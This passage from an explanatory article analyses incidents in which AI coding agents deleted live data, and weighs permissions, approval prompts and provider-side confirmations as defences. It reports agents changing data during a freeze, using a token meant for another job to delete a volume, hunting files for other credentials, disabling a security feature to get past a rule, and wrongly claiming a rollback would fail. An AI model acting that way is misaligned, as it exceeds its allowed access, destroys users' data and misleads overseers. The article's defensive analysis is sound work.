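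Crane also published the agent's answer when asked why it had deleted the volume, which listed the rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than Crane suggests, because a model writes such an explanation after the fact, and it may not describe what caused the action. Replit's agent was also confident, but wrong, when it said that a rollback would not work.

### Bad judgment and broad permissions

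Each accident seems to have needed both a mistake by the agent and a permission or setting that let the mistake do damage.

| Accident | What the agent got wrong | What people had left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Changed data during a freeze | One database for testing and live use |
| Kiro | Disputed | A role with more permissions than its user expected |
| DataTalks.Club | Used the live platform's state file to delete duplicates | Two projects in one setup, with too little protection against deletion |
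| PocketOS | Used a token meant for another job, and guessed that the volume was only for testing | A token for the whole account, and an API with no undo |

Anthropic's post on building auto mode separates overeager behavior, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. In the PocketOS deletion, taking the token was overeager, and the guess about the volume was a mistake. Anthropic's incident log describes similar overeager behavior by an agent that hit a sign-in error and began searching files for other tokens. Some of the commands flagged in InfraBench also removed obstacles, for example by switching off a security feature to get past one rule.

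Amazon is right that a person could have misused Kiro's role too. That is a reason to narrow roles, but it doesn't excuse the agent's mistake, because the engineer had presumably held the same permissions before without deleting anything important. Permissions are easier to fix than an agent's judgment, because an administrator can narrow a role in an afternoon and check that it worked, while nobody can check in advance every decision an agent will make.

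These four cases don't give an accident rate, because both the number of accidents and the number of successful runs are unknown. People rarely write posts about an agent that deleted the right duplicates, and companies may keep quiet about embarrassing failures. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all had an audience and a dramatic story. The recoveries may also be unrepresentative, since Grigorev and Crane got their data back from copies that they couldn't see and hadn't known they could rely on.

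### Would a prompt have helped?

If people approve nearly everything, prompts may serve little purpose, and users could turn them all off or keep only those for deletions, spending and changes to production. The usual argument for keeping those few is that they take little time and catch the worst cases. The claim about time is easy to accept. If the club's site takes 40 commands and the treasurer gives each prompt 15 seconds, the treasurer spends ten minutes glancing at prompts. Three prompts at a full minute each take three minutes and give the treasurer time to read them.

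They would be less certain to catch the worst cases. Even early in a session, the paid testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. But those prompts looked like all the others, and nobody seems to have tested how people respond to a rare prompt that looks different. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people read the plans.

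In the PocketOS case, an approval prompt would probably have prevented the deletion. Crane hadn't asked the agent to delete anything, so a request to delete a volume would have stood out. He doesn't say whether Cursor showed a prompt. Lemkin had asked the agent to wait for approval, so a software-enforced pause would have given him what he wanted.

Grigorev's accident is the difficult case, because he knew the agent was about to run `terraform destroy` and agreed. A prompt showing only the command would have told him nothing new. A list of what Terraform was about to delete, including the course database, would very likely have stopped him, since an hour earlier he had noticed that a list of new resources made no sense. Terraform normally shows such a list and asks for confirmation, but in his timeline Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

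None of the four accidents involved spending. The closest case is Posta's unwanted AWS sign-up, described earlier. An approval prompt before opening an account or buying something would be too rare to bother anyone.

It also matters whether the prompt comes from the agent's tool or from the cloud provider. Claude Code users can stay in auto mode and add rules that force a prompt for chosen commands. These rules match a command as written, so a rule about `terraform destroy` would not have covered the direct API request at PocketOS. If the provider requires confirmation, the requirement applies however the request is sent. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by email or text message. An agent can type a name, so a message to the owner's phone would be a stronger check.

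Railway's 48-hour window only requires somebody to notice a deletion within two days, rather than at the moment it happens, and Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes. For deleted data, this is probably more useful than any approval prompt. It doesn't help with mistakes whose effects reach beyond the provider, such as a published members' list or a week of email lost to a wrong domain record, so the club would still want to be asked before the agent takes actions that risk those.
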